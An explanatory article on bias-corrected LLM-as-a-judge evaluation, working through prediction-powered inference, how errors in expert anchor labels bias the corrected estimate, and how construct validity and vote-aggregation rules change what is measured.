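# What bias-corrected AI evaluations measure when the experts can be wrong

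## How a few expert labels correct many model judgements

Bias-corrected evaluation measures the quality of an AI system's output by combining a few verdicts from human experts with many more from a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots). The model's verdicts cost less than the experts', but they are often wrong and people trust them less. Statistical methods published since 2023, with older roots in survey research, use the expert verdicts to estimate how much higher or lower the model's verdicts are on average than the experts', then subtract that difference from the model's average. The result comes with a mathematical guarantee about the average verdict the experts would have given if they had judged every item.

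Evaluators use language models to grade AI output because much of it has no answer key and experts take a long time to read it. Software can mark a multiple-choice exam, but an essay, a proof or a page of search results needs a reader. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) describes a test on a live search system in which experts spent two hours supplying 100 labels. At that pace, 60,000 labels would take 1,200 hours. Divekar put the cost of having a language model grade 60,000 shopping queries at $946, or $79 with a smaller model. This arrangement is usually called LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model), and the grading model is called the judge.

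An item might be an AI system's answer to a medical question. The truth, T, is whether the answer is correct, whoever judges it. The expert label, E, is an expert's verdict on the answer, and the judge label, J, is a language model's verdict. If 1 means correct and 0 means incorrect, the average of T over many answers is the share that are correct, the average of E is the share that experts approve, and the average of J is the share that the judge approves. Any two of these shares can differ.

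### Why the raw average misleads

The simplest way to use a judge is to report the average of J as the system's accuracy. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this average only estimates how often the judge approves an answer. Suppose half of a system's answers are correct, and the judge approves 95% of the correct ones and 30% of the incorrect ones. It will approve 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 30% = 62.5% of all answers. Grading more answers would make the estimate more precise, but it would still approach 62.5% instead of the system's true accuracy of 50%.

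In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had a small judge, an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Llama 3.1, decide whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. Two people labelled the same 200 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and another language model broke the tie on the 30 where they disagreed. This consensus accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge accepted 86.0% when its prompt included one set of four grading examples, three of them acceptances. It accepted 66 answers that the consensus rejected and rejected 7 that the consensus accepted.

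With a different set of examples, two acceptances and two rejections, the same judge accepted 55.5% of the answers, which is within a point of the consensus rate. It still wasn't a good judge, because it disagreed with the consensus on 82 of the 200 answers. It accepted 40 that the consensus rejected and rejected 42 that the consensus accepted, so the errors happened to nearly cancel out. Fiedler writes that the raw average is unbiased only when the judge is perfect, though strictly it can also come out right when errors cancel by chance. To find out which of the two situations applies, somebody has to compare the judge's labels with human labels.

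Many researchers misuse comparisons between judge and human scores. They report good agreement on a sample, then run their statistics on the raw judge scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found this practice in published papers across several fields and tested it by simulation. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest where agreement counted as "almost perfect". This can happen because an agreement score reflects how much the judge and humans differ, while an average also depends on the direction of the differences. A judge that matches the experts on 95 answers in 100 and wrongly approves the other five inflates the average by five points. If it does this for one system but not its rival, and the two are close, the worse system can come out ahead.

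### The correction, worked through

The remedy is to measure the lean directly. The evaluator draws a small random sample of the items and has experts label it. This sample is the expert anchor. Since the judge has labelled everything, each anchor item has both an E and a J, and the average difference between them shows how far the judge is out. The corrected estimate adds that difference to the judge's overall average:

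$$\text{corrected estimate} = \text{mean}(J \text{ over all } N \text{ items}) + \text{mean}(E - J \text{ over the } n \text{ anchor items})$$

Suppose a model judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers. Experts also grade a random sample of 200 of them and approve 70%, while the judge approves 81% of the same sample. The judge's approval rate is 11 points higher than the experts', so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 80 + (70 − 81) = 69%.

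The judge's labels can improve on the experts' 70% because they show how the anchor differs from the full set of answers. The judge approved 81% of the anchor but only 80% of the full set, so the anchor happens to contain slightly too many answers that the judge likes. If the experts tend to like the same answers, their 70% is probably slightly too high, and the formula subtracts one percentage point.

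The best-known methods built on this idea are called prediction-powered inference (PPI). Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced PPI in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists who want to use machine-learning predictions in place of scarce measurements. They extended the idea from averages to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. They note that for a plain average, their formula is the "difference estimator" of survey sampling, which statisticians already used when they had a rough figure for everyone and a careful one for a few. Egami and colleagues (2023) published a similar method, design-based supervised learning, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. It is meant for social scientists who have language models label large collections of documents and then run regressions on the labels. Evaluators of AI systems have since taken up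 PPI in particular. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites eight papers from 2024 to 2026 that apply it to AI evaluation.

### What the guarantee covers

The target of an estimate, which statisticians call the estimand, is the quantity the evaluator wants to measure. As the data grow, an estimate can settle on a different quantity. For example, the raw judge average settles on the judge's approval rate, even if it is reported as the system's accuracy. In the worked case, the target is the share of the 10,000 answers that the experts would approve if they read them all. An estimate is unbiased if its average over all the anchors that the random draw could have produced equals the target. A single unbiased estimate can still miss the target, and another draw of 200 might have given 66% or 72%.

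A confidence interval puts a range on that luck. Suppose that in the anchor the judge approved 26 answers that the experts rejected, and rejected 4 that they approved. Then E − J is −1 on 26 items, +1 on 4 and 0 on the remaining 170. Its average is −0.11, as before, and its variance is about 0.14. The usual 95% interval is

$$0.69 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.14/200} \approx 0.69 \pm 0.05$$

or roughly 64% to 74%. The 200 expert labels by themselves would have given 70% plus or minus 6 points, so the judge's 10,000 labels have bought a modest gain in precision. (Angelopoulos and colleagues treat the large pile as itself a sample from some wider population. That adds a second term under the root, here too small to matter.)

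Coverage is the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the stated target. A 95% interval should contain it 95% of the time, and Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that their interval does so at least that often as both samples grow large. Intervals around raw model labels have no such guarantee. In one demonstration by Egami and colleagues, coverage was 40% with labels that were 90% accurate.

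The judge's quality plays no part in the proof of unbiasedness, which takes two lines. Write $\bar{J}$ and $\bar{E}$ for the averages of J and E over all N items. On average over the possible draws, the mean of a random sample equals the mean of the whole, so

$$\text{average of the corrected estimate} = \bar{J} + \text{average anchor mean of } (E - J)$$

$$= \bar{J} + (\bar{E} - \bar{J}) = \bar{E}$$

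The judge's average is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *No Free Lunch* and note that it holds for any judge. If a judge approved every answer, the corrected estimate would be 100 + (70 − 100) = 70%, which is the experts' own figure. Such a judge adds no information, but it doesn't distort the average either.

The correction depends on drawing the anchor at random. Items can have different chances of selection, as long as the evaluator knows those chances and none of them is zero. Suppose experts want to concentrate on long answers, so each long answer has a 1 in 10 chance of entering the anchor and each short one has a 1 in 100 chance. The evaluator then multiplies the difference E − J by 10 for each long answer in the anchor and by 100 for each short one, adds up the results, and divides by N. Each item's weight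 cancels its chance of selection, so the average over draws is again $\bar{E} - \bar{J}$. Egami and colleagues built their method on the condition that these chances are known and nonzero, which researchers can ensure because they choose the sampling probabilities themselves.

If experts choose the anchor answers for convenience, the probability of selecting each answer is unknown, and the proof does not apply. If they label the easy answers, where the judge seldom errs, the correction will be too small for the hard ones. The correction also fails if someone rewrites the judge's instructions until its verdicts match the experts' on those 200 answers, because its errors there no longer resemble its errors elsewhere. This is a real risk, since Arawjo observes that judging tools rarely keep the labels for adjusting a judge separate from the labels for checking it.

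With a proper anchor, a few expert labels can correct many judge labels. In the search-system test, Divekar combined the 100 human labels with 8,400 judge labels to rank three versions of the system. The judge's labels alone could not separate the three, because the judge overrated all of them by similar amounts. A live trial with customers then confirmed the corrected ranking, and the winning version raised daily sales by about 4%. Sales are a check that doesn't depend on the labels, although a random guess would also rank three systems correctly one time in six.

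### How current papers word the promise

Divekar (2026) calls PPI "provably unbiased regardless of the LLM judge's error profile". Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, also promise "provably unbiased" comparisons between machine-translation systems. Both claims are correct about the judge's errors. But an estimate is always unbiased for some particular target, and the proof above, which doesn't use T, shows only that the estimate is unbiased for the average expert label.

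The names that authors give to human labels can easily obscure the difference between the expert label E and the truth T. Divekar's correction measures how the judge departs from "human ground truth", and his corrected estimates stay "centered on the true value". Mani and colleagues call human labels "gold-standard labels" and "true labels". Fiedler names "true accuracy" as the target and corrects the judge with a set of items where "the true label is known from human annotation". Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) state the assumption E = T most explicitly in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, where the human label "represents the latent truth". This assumption allows an author to read a theorem about $\bar{E}$ as a theorem about the truth, but the mathematics alone does not justify that reading.

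The assumption was easier to grant in the setting where PPI began. Angelopoulos and colleagues imagined a scientist with a model that predicts some phenomenon and an experimental technique that measures it, and they described the measurements as "trusted but scarce". Similar vocabulary is now used in AI evaluation. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives both laboratory assays from clinical trials and expert opinions on a chatbot's answers as examples of costly gold-standard labels. Both can be wrong, but laboratories usually know how often their assays err, while few evaluators know how often their experts do.

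Substituting expert judgement for the truth may be harmless for some tasks. Gao and colleagues call translation quality "inherently subjective" and take the "true human score difference" as their target, and perhaps there is no further fact about a translation's quality beyond how people score it. But a diagnosis or a proof is right or wrong whatever the experts think of it. Egami and colleagues, who devised one of these methods, listed its sensitivity to the accuracy of the gold-standard labels among its limitations.

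In the worked case, the experts approved 140 of the 200 anchor answers. If some of those approvals were mistakes, what does the 69% estimate measure?

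## What the corrected estimate converges to when experts err

The 69% is still an estimate of the experts' approval rate, including their mistaken approvals. Suppose 20 of the 140 approved answers in the anchor were wrong and 6 of the 60 rejected ones were correct. Then 140 − 20 + 6 = 126 of the 200 answers were correct, or 63%, so the experts' 70% was seven points too high. The correction cannot detect this error because its formula uses only E and J.

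Write $\bar{T}$ for the average of T over all N items. The distance between the corrected estimate and $\bar{T}$ is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{corrected estimate} - \bar{T} = (\text{corrected estimate} - \bar{E}) + (\bar{E} - \bar{T})$$

The first part is random sampling error, which averages zero and typically halves when the evaluator quadruples the anchor. The second part is the experts' average error, which does not depend on n, N, or which answers enter the anchor. On average over draws, the corrected estimate therefore misses the truth by exactly $\bar{E} - \bar{T}$.

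### How the two kinds of mistake combine

With yes/no labels, an expert can reject a correct answer or approve a wrong one. Let θ be the true share of correct answers (another name for $\bar{T}$), s the chance that experts approve a correct answer, and c the chance that they reject a wrong one. Experts approve a fraction s of the correct answers and a fraction 1 − c of the wrong ones, so

$$\bar{E} = s\theta + (1 - c)(1 - \theta)$$

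This is the calculation that earlier turned a system with 50% accuracy into one with a 62.5% approval rate, with the experts now in the judge's place. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same formula to correct a judge's errors. They define "true accuracy" as accuracy with respect to human judgement, so in their setting the experts have no error to correct. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, apply the formula to the humans as well. They write the resulting bias as

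$$\bar{E} - \theta = (1 - c)(1 - \theta) - (1 - s)\theta$$

which is the share of all answers that experts wrongly approve minus the share that they wrongly reject.

If a system is right 90% of the time, and experts approve 85% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, then the correct answers they approve make up 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% of all answers, and the wrong answers they approve make up 0.30 × 0.10 = 3%. The corrected estimate therefore converges to 79.5%, which is 10.5 points below the system's true accuracy.

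The width of the confidence interval depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. Chen and colleagues show that for yes/no labels the variance of E − J is the rate of disagreement minus the square of the gap between the two approval rates. If the judge disagrees with the experts on 20% of answers and its approval rate differs from theirs by five points, the variance is 0.20 − 0.05² = 0.1975. With so many judge labels that their own sampling error is negligible, an interval centred on the target looks like this:

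| Expert labels | 95% interval centred on 79.5% | Share of intervals containing the experts' rate (79.5%) | Share of intervals containing the true rate (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 62% to 97% | 95% | 78% |
| 100 | 71% to 88% | 95% | 34% |
| 400 | 75% to 84% | 95% | 0.3% |

The last two columns use the usual bell-curve approximation, which is rough at 25 labels. The interval usually contains the true rate with 25 labels, but only because it is so wide, and almost never contains it with 400. Coverage of the stated target stays at 95% throughout, so checking the method against its own guarantee would not reveal the problem. An evaluator who believes that the target is the truth would be most confident and most often wrong with the largest anchor.

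The direction of the bias depends on the system as well as the experts. The experts in this example approve 85% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so the rate they report must lie between 30% and 85% whatever system they grade. A system that is right 30% of the time would get 46.5% from them. Lee and colleagues work out where a judge's two kinds of error cancel, and the same expression for these experts gives

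$$\theta = \frac{1 - c}{(1 - c) + (1 - s)} = \frac{0.30}{0.45} \approx 0.67$$

Experts who err overrate any system whose accuracy is below the point where their errors cancel out, and underrate any system above it. If that point lies between 50% and 90%, experts whose error rates stay the same will go from overrating a system to underrating it as it improves from 50% to 90%.

When the property is rare, even small expert error rates can cause a large bias in the estimate. Suppose that 1% of a system's outputs are dangerous, and that experts flag 90% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the safe ones. They label about 98% of outputs correctly, but they flag 0.90 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 2.88% of outputs, almost three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of their flags are false alarms. In medicine and satellite mapping, researchers often check a classifier against labels that experts made by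 eye. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, warns that even small errors in those labels can lead to large bias, including in the estimate of how common a class is.

### Whether noise averages out

For some numerical scores, experts err in both directions and their mistakes cancel out given enough labels. Suppose experts grade essays from 0 to 100, and each grade misses the essay's true quality by about 10 points, as often above as below. Over an anchor of 400 essays, these misses typically shift the average by about half a point, and a larger anchor reduces the shift further. Here $\bar{E}$ converges to $\bar{T}$, and the corrected estimate converges to the truth. Economists who work with surveys call this classical measurement error. *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (2025) defines it as error that averages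 zero and is independent of the true value. When it affects the outcome that a researcher is trying to explain, it makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.

Errors in yes/no labels cannot satisfy that definition. The only way to mislabel a correct answer (T = 1) is to label it 0, an error of −1, and the only way to mislabel a wrong answer (T = 0) is to label it 1, an error of +1. The average error is therefore negative on correct answers and positive on wrong ones. *Causal Inference with a Hidden Treatment* (2024) makes this argument for any yes/no variable and concludes that both averages are zero only when there are no errors. The errors in the two groups can still cancel in the overall average, but only if experts wrongly approve as many answers as they wrongly reject.

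Even purely random mistakes don't usually meet that condition. Imagine that experts judge every answer perfectly and then a slip of the pen reverses each verdict with probability e. Both kinds of answer now have the same error rate, so s = c = 1 − e, and the formula becomes

$$\bar{E} = \theta + e(1 - 2\theta)$$

For a system that is right 95% of the time and a slip rate of 10%, this gives 0.95 − 0.09 = 0.86. In a thousand answers, 950 are correct, and the experts mistakenly reject 95 of them. The other 50 are wrong, and the experts mistakenly approve 5. Slips are random and equally likely on correct and wrong answers, but most of them fall on correct answers because most answers are correct. Their effects on the estimate cancel only when exactly half the answers are correct. As the system improves, a larger share of the answers that experts reject are actually correct.

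Numerical scores near the ends of the scale have much the same problem as yes/no labels. If an essay deserves 100 out of 100, a grading error can only lower its grade. If most answers on a five-point scale deserve a five, random errors will pull the average down.

Collecting several labels per answer can bring the estimate closer to the system's true accuracy, which labeling more answers cannot do. Suppose five experts label each answer, each independently gets 10% of their verdicts wrong, and the majority decides. The majority is wrong only when at least three experts err on the same answer, which happens on fewer than 1% of answers. The estimate for the 95% system then settles at about 94%, instead of the 86% it reaches with one label per answer. The noise averages out here because the other experts usually outvote a mistaken verdict before the answer is counted as correct or wrong.

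This remedy depends on the experts making their mistakes independently. Experts make a shared error when several of them make the same mistake on the same item. If all five are wrong about the same 10% of answers, the majority is wrong about them too, and the estimate goes back to 86%. A common cause is systematic error, in which experts err in the same direction on a recognisable kind of item. For example, doctors who trained before a treatment guideline changed might all reject answers that follow the new guideline, and asking more of these doctors would not correct the error.

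Majority voting can also go wrong when experts have different standards. In simulations for *STABLEVAL* (2026), its error grew when the annotators included both strict and lenient ones. Chew and Williams write in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) that when two people label each item in an anchor, using either person's label, or a majority vote, in place of a correct one "inherits the human bias".

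### Comparisons between systems

Evaluators often care less about a system's exact accuracy than about whether it beats a rival. The experts' errors might then seem harmless, since they affect both systems. If s and c are the same for both, this is partly right. Subtracting one system's approval rate from the other's gives

$$\bar{E}_A - \bar{E}_B = (s + c - 1)(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

With s = 0.85 and c = 0.70, the factor is 0.55, so a true lead of ten points appears as 5.5. The ranking stays correct as long as s + c is greater than 1, which only requires that experts approve correct answers more often than wrong ones. Medical statisticians have long known about this shrinkage. *Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model* (2019) credits a 1954 paper by Bross with showing that errors in a yes/no outcome pull an estimated effect towards zero when the errors don't depend on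 a person's group.

Detecting the smaller gap takes roughly 1/0.55², or 3.3, times as many expert labels if the variance stays about the same. But when one system has a large lead, the ranking can remain correct despite many bad labels. In the *STABLEVAL* simulations, rankings remained more than 98.8% accurate even with up to 40% adversarial annotators, though they became more sensitive to noise when the systems were close in quality.

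The order can reverse if experts recognise one system's correct answers more readily than the other's. Let system A be right 90% of the time and system B 80%. Suppose experts reject 80% of wrong answers from either system, but approve only 80% of A's correct answers and 95% of B's. Perhaps A gives terse answers or uses unfamiliar methods, while B explains itself in the way the experts were taught. Then

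$$\bar{E}_A = 0.80 \times 0.90 + 0.20 \times 0.10 = 0.74$$

$$\bar{E}_B = 0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.20 = 0.80$$

and the worse system leads by six points. The corrected estimates settle on these two figures. If the variance of E − J is 0.1975 for each system, as before, and each has its own anchor, a 95% interval centred on the six-point difference excludes zero once the anchors have about 420 labels each. The evaluator could then report a statistically significant win for the wrong system.

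A smaller difference in recognition than in this example can also erase A's ten-point lead. If experts approve 95% of B's correct answers, the lead is gone once they approve fewer than about 87% of A's. Fiedler observes that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one, because the assumptions behind a judge's correction may hold better for one model than for another. The same concern applies to the experts used in the correction.

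An experiment with language-model judges gives an example of convergence on a wrong order. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built pools of 30 answers from true and false statements, so they knew exactly how good each answer was. Five answers in each pool contained only true statements. The researchers also gave some of the 30 answers, chosen independently of quality, authoritative-sounding elaboration that added no content. They then asked the judges to compare the answers in pairs.

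When they ranked the answers by the verdicts of one small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, the top five contained only half of the best answers on average. Further comparisons didn't help, because the ranking was settling on a mixture of quality and elaboration. When a better answer leads in quality by less than its rival gains from elaboration, they write, "no amount of additional comparisons removes the error". The most capable judges tested did not favour elaboration this way, and the study included no human experts. But any labeller whose preferences follow something other than quality would produce the same pattern, and an anchor made of such labels would pass it on to the corrected estimate.

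### When the judge makes the experts' mistakes

So far, the judge has affected only the width of the interval. It also matters in another way when the experts can be wrong, because the correction counts every disagreement with them as the judge's error, even when the judge is right.

A perfect judge, whose label J always equals the truth T, approves exactly 90% of the 90% system's answers. The experts approve 79.5%, so the correction subtracts 10.5 points on average and lowers a correct estimate to 79.5%. The perfect judge also looks mediocre, because it agrees with the experts on only 83.5% of answers. The experts are wrong about the other 13.5% + 3% = 16.5%.

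A judge that has learned to copy the experts, mistakes included, might disagree with them on just 2% of answers, half in each direction. It must then be wrong about at least 14.5% of answers. But where the judge and expert make the same mistake, E − J is zero, so the mistake doesn't show up in the anchor. The corrected estimate again converges to 79.5%.

The copying judge gives a much narrower interval. With an anchor of 400, the variance of E − J is 0.02 and the interval is about ±1.4 points. The judge that disagrees with the experts on 20% of answers gives ±4.4 and would need almost ten times as many expert labels to match the copying judge. The perfect judge gives ±3.8, only slightly narrower than the ±4.0 from 400 expert labels without any judge, so copying the experts narrows the interval here far more than being correct does. All of these intervals centre on the same wrong value, and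 the copying judge's interval runs from about 78% to 81%.

This follows from how PPI gains precision. Mani and colleagues study PPI++, a later version that adjusts how much weight the judge's labels receive. They prove that it is more precise than the expert labels alone only if the judge's labels correlate strongly enough with the experts', and that the required correlation depends on the size of the anchor. A judge can meet that requirement by matching the experts' errors as well as their correct labels. An evaluator who tries several judges and keeps the one with the narrowest interval will therefore favour both kinds of agreement.

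Researchers who evaluate medical tests face the same problem. They compare a new test for an infection with an established one, which also makes mistakes. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, calls agreement with the reference test "apparent" performance. He reanalysed data on BinaxNOW, a widely used rapid test for COVID-19. The study behind its emergency authorisation compared it with PCR, a laboratory test, and found that BinaxNOW missed 15.4% of the people whom PCR had identified as infected.

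But PCR misses infections too. Obradović assumed, from earlier research, that it detects 90 of every 100 infected people and never gives a false positive. The rapid test caught 84.6% of those 90, or about 76 people. If it caught none of the ten whom PCR missed, it missed 23.9% of all infections. It may have caught a few of them, so he estimated that it missed between 20% and 23.9%. The study had counted the infected people whom both tests missed as healthy people with correct negative results.

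A test can look better than it is when it shares the reference test's mistakes, and worse when the two tests' mistakes are independent. Obradović describes a "tendency to wrongly agree", which is plausible when two tests use the same type of sample. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a new test detects 80% of cases and the reference test detects only half. If the two tests miss cases independently, the new test appears to detect the correct 80%. If their results among the sick have a correlation of 0.4, it appears to detect 96%. False positives can inflate the estimate too, because a healthy person who tests positive on both counts as a correct detection, as *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* explains.

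A judge and its experts can depend on each other more closely than two swabs do, because evaluators often choose or adjust a judge to match human labels. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) studies how to adjust a model's stated confidence to match how often the model is right. It warns that tuning this confidence to match annotators' agreement can make it match the true labels less well. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether a judge can replace human annotators. According to the paper, shared errors limit every test that uses human labels as its reference. In simulation, they affected the paper's own test less than others, but still affected it.

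The same can happen with opinions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a critique of training models on human ratings, considers questions on which annotators have no settled view. If their answers depend on the question's wording, and a judge reacts to the wording in the same way, the annotators and the judge will agree without either having assessed anything. The paper recommends changing the wording during validation to separate this kind of agreement from a shared assessment.

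An evaluator who has only E and J cannot make that separation from the rates alone. An approval rate of 79.5% fits flawless experts and a system that is right 79.5% of the time. It also fits the experts in the worked example and a system that is right 90% of the time, or a system that is right only 70% of the time if experts approve 95% of its correct answers and 43% of its wrong ones. A judge that agrees with the experts on 98% of answers is compatible with all three cases. Choi and colleagues conclude more generally that if nobody knows how reliable the humans are, one label per answer doesn't determine the system's accuracy. The evaluator then has to add assumptions, collect repeated labels, or pay for adjudication, which is a further, more careful decision on already labelled answers.

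## The view that expert judgement is itself the target

The experts' average verdict can differ from the truth only if there is a truth apart from their verdict. There is one for a diagnosis, but this is less clear for some other properties that evaluators ask about, such as whether a comment is toxic, or whether a reply is helpful or breaks a company's content policy. On one view, these questions have no correct answer beyond the one that suitable people give when they apply suitable instructions. The experts' average error, $\bar{E} - \bar{T}$, is then zero by definition, and the corrected estimate converges to what the evaluator wanted to know.

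This view is most plausible for content policies. Suppose a platform bans harassment, and its rules say that three trained reviewers read the whole thread and decide by majority vote. If someone complains that a comment the reviewers cleared was really harassment, the platform can answer that its ban covers what the reviewers judge to be harassment, much as a gymnast's score is the score that the judges award. Another team can train its own reviewers in the same way and see whether it gets the same rate of harassment, and an auditor can check whether the reviewers read the threads. Neither could do much with a target like "real harassment", because there is no record of which comments really are harassment.

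Chew and Williams take this approach in their method for correcting estimates with noisy human labels. For subjective tasks, they define an item's true label as the one it would receive under "the target adjudication protocol", as opposed to an externally verified truth. Under this definition, a reviewer who clicks the wrong button or skips the thread can still make a mistake, because following the protocol would have led to a different verdict. But a reviewer who follows the protocol properly cannot be wrong.

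They add that a conclusion about an objective property needs an assumption beyond the definition, "that the adjudication protocol itself captures that construct". The word "construct" comes from the social sciences, where researchers have argued for decades about how to tell whether a procedure measures what it is supposed to.

### Construct validity

A construct is a property, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status, that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) distinguish a construct from its operationalisation, the procedure that turns observations into a number. Construct validity is how well the operationalisation matches the construct.

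They point out that even height involves some choices. Somebody has to decide whether shoes and hair count, and for a person who uses a wheelchair, sitting height may matter more than standing height. Once those choices are made, repeated measurements with an unbiased ruler converge to the person's height. The heights people report on dating websites don't, because both men and women tend to overstate them, men more often and by more.

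One of their examples is the British benefits system Universal Credit, which used an explicit, repeatable procedure that could still get a claimant's income wrong. It measured monthly income over a rolling one-month period. Human Rights Watch reported that if someone received a monthly salary of £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April, the system might record £2,000 of income for one month and cut the person's benefit. Repeating the calculation would have produced the same £2,000. Officials could have defined "monthly income" as whatever the calculation returned, but the claimant would still have earned £1,000 a month.

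Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) carried this distinction over to AI evaluation in *Position*, which describes four levels of measurement. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word, and the systematised concept is one explicit definition of it. The instruments are the guidelines, annotators and scoring rules that apply the definition, and they produce the measurements.

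The running example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator might define it by particular patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, and then has to choose who will look for them. Sociolinguists are practised at spotting linguistic patterns, members of the groups bring their own experience, and crowdworkers cost the least. People can therefore disagree about whether the definition fits the concept, and separately about whether the annotators apply it well. An evaluator who names the whole protocol as the target hides the first disagreement without settling it.

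The separation also explains how measurements of subjective things can be wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines the use of language models as judges, defines measurement error as the difference between a score and the systematised concept it is meant to represent. So an annotator can be wrong about whether a sentence compares a group to animals, even if people disagree about whether such comparisons are always demeaning.

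Validity is harder to check without an answer key, but Wallach and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence. Members of the groups can read the definition and notice what is missing, such as slurs or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". The evaluator can check that the scores resemble those from another established measure of demeaning text and don't match a measure of general hostility too closely. If demeaning text is known to be a common cause of user complaints, the scores should also correlate with complaints. These checks don't reveal T for any item, but they can show that a protocol is failing, which should not be possible if the protocol's verdict alone determined whether a text is demeaning.

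Some researchers object that they already check their instruments against labelled data. Wallach and colleagues reply that such checks use "a single, very narrow definition of validity". Their reply also applies to checking a judge against an expert anchor.

### What disagreement among experts means

A protocol has to name its experts, and they will often disagree. Evaluators usually treat the disagreement as noise around a correct answer. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, credit Aroyo and Welty (2015) and Plank (2022) with the view that people label a text differently because it supports more than one reading. They call this human label variation.

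They write the two interpretations as two statistical models. In the first, every item has one true value, and labels depart from it because the item is difficult, because the annotator has a lasting tendency to err, or because of a passing lapse. In the second, each annotator has a truth of their own. If $\mu_j$ is the common interpretation of item j, annotator i's truth is

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

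where $\delta_{ij}$ is the stable difference in how that person reads the item. Under the second model, annotators err when they fail to express their own view, for instance through distraction.

Two of the paper's invented examples show how hard it is to choose between these models. In one, two people each rate the remark "You're being ridiculous" twice. One finds it offensive both times and the other finds it inoffensive both times, and each is right by their own standard. In the other, two people each judge twice the claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures. The one with medical knowledge marks it true both times, and the other wrongly marks it false both times. The pattern of agreement is the same in both examples, so telling them apart requires knowledge of vitamin D.

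Chew and colleagues propose a statistical test that looks for more structure in the disagreement. They tried it on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first and had written down their reasons. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, in a blinded review. The odds that a label differed from the consensus were about nine times higher on ambiguous pairs than on other pairs. But annotators mostly stood by their own labels on the ambiguous pairs, and the odds that they later rejected one were about a third lower than on other pairs.

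The researchers conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared one. The evidence is suggestive at best. They identified the ambiguous pairs from the annotations, so the ninefold figure is partly circular. In their model, differences in how strictly people reviewed labels had a variance of 1.16, but differences between sentence pairs had nearly as much (0.94), and the tendency of particular annotators to side with each other had only 0.23. The researchers caution that two annotators can agree because they share a poor shortcut or had the same training, and that a split may separate specialists from novices. They call the result "evidence toward, not a proof of" human label variation.

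A second method uses extra annotators to measure disagreement. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give two new people the same instructions as the model and count how often the people and the model depart from the reference labels. If the people are one category off on 20% of items and the model on 30%, the researchers attribute 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.30) = 40% of the model's one-category errors to the ambiguity of the task. They warn that pushing a model to agree with human labels more closely than the ambiguity allows can fit it to the annotators' biases.

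That warning is useful for anyone choosing a judge by its agreement with experts. But the calculation treats people's disagreement with the reference as a sign of ambiguity, when it may be a mistake. The researchers try to limit careless mistakes by using people with relevant expertise, a small sample and no time limit. These precautions would not help if the new annotators shared a misconception. The method would then count some of the model's errors as acceptable because people made similar ones.

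### How the voting rule changes the target

An evaluator who wants one number has to combine the experts' votes, whether or not their disagreement is error, and the result depends on how the votes are combined. Suppose five experts grade every answer and split three to two in favour each time. If the majority decides, the approval rate is 100%. If each answer's score is the share of experts who approved it, the rate is 60%. If one expert, picked at random for each answer, decides alone, every answer gets a yes or no and the rate is again 60% on average. If approval must be unanimous, the rate is 0%.

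The same expert opinions can be combined to measure different things. The majority rule measures how many answers a panel would pass, and the mean vote measures how often a single expert would approve. A platform that removes comments by panel decision may want the majority rule, while a company that wants to know how its users will react to a chatbot may want the mean vote. Asking one random expert about each answer gives the same overall rate as the mean vote, but with only one vote per answer, there is no way to tell which answers experts disagree on.

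The rule for combining votes can also decide which of two systems wins. Suppose the experts approve every one of system A's answers by three to two, as above, while they unanimously approve 80% of system B's answers and unanimously reject the rest. A wins by majority vote, 100% to 80%, but B wins by mean vote, 80% to 60%. A larger anchor would make the evaluator more confident of whichever result the rule gives.

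Under a majority rule, the result also depends on the number of experts. If 60% of a large pool of experts would approve any given answer, and a fresh panel is drawn from the pool for each answer, a panel of one approves 60% of the answers, a panel of three 65%, a panel of five 68% and a panel of 101 about 98%. The mean vote is 60% on average for any size of panel. The same arithmetic brings the estimate closer to the truth when experts make independent mistakes about a question with a correct answer. But if the 40% who object have a reasonable view of their own, a larger panel only makes their disagreement harder to see.

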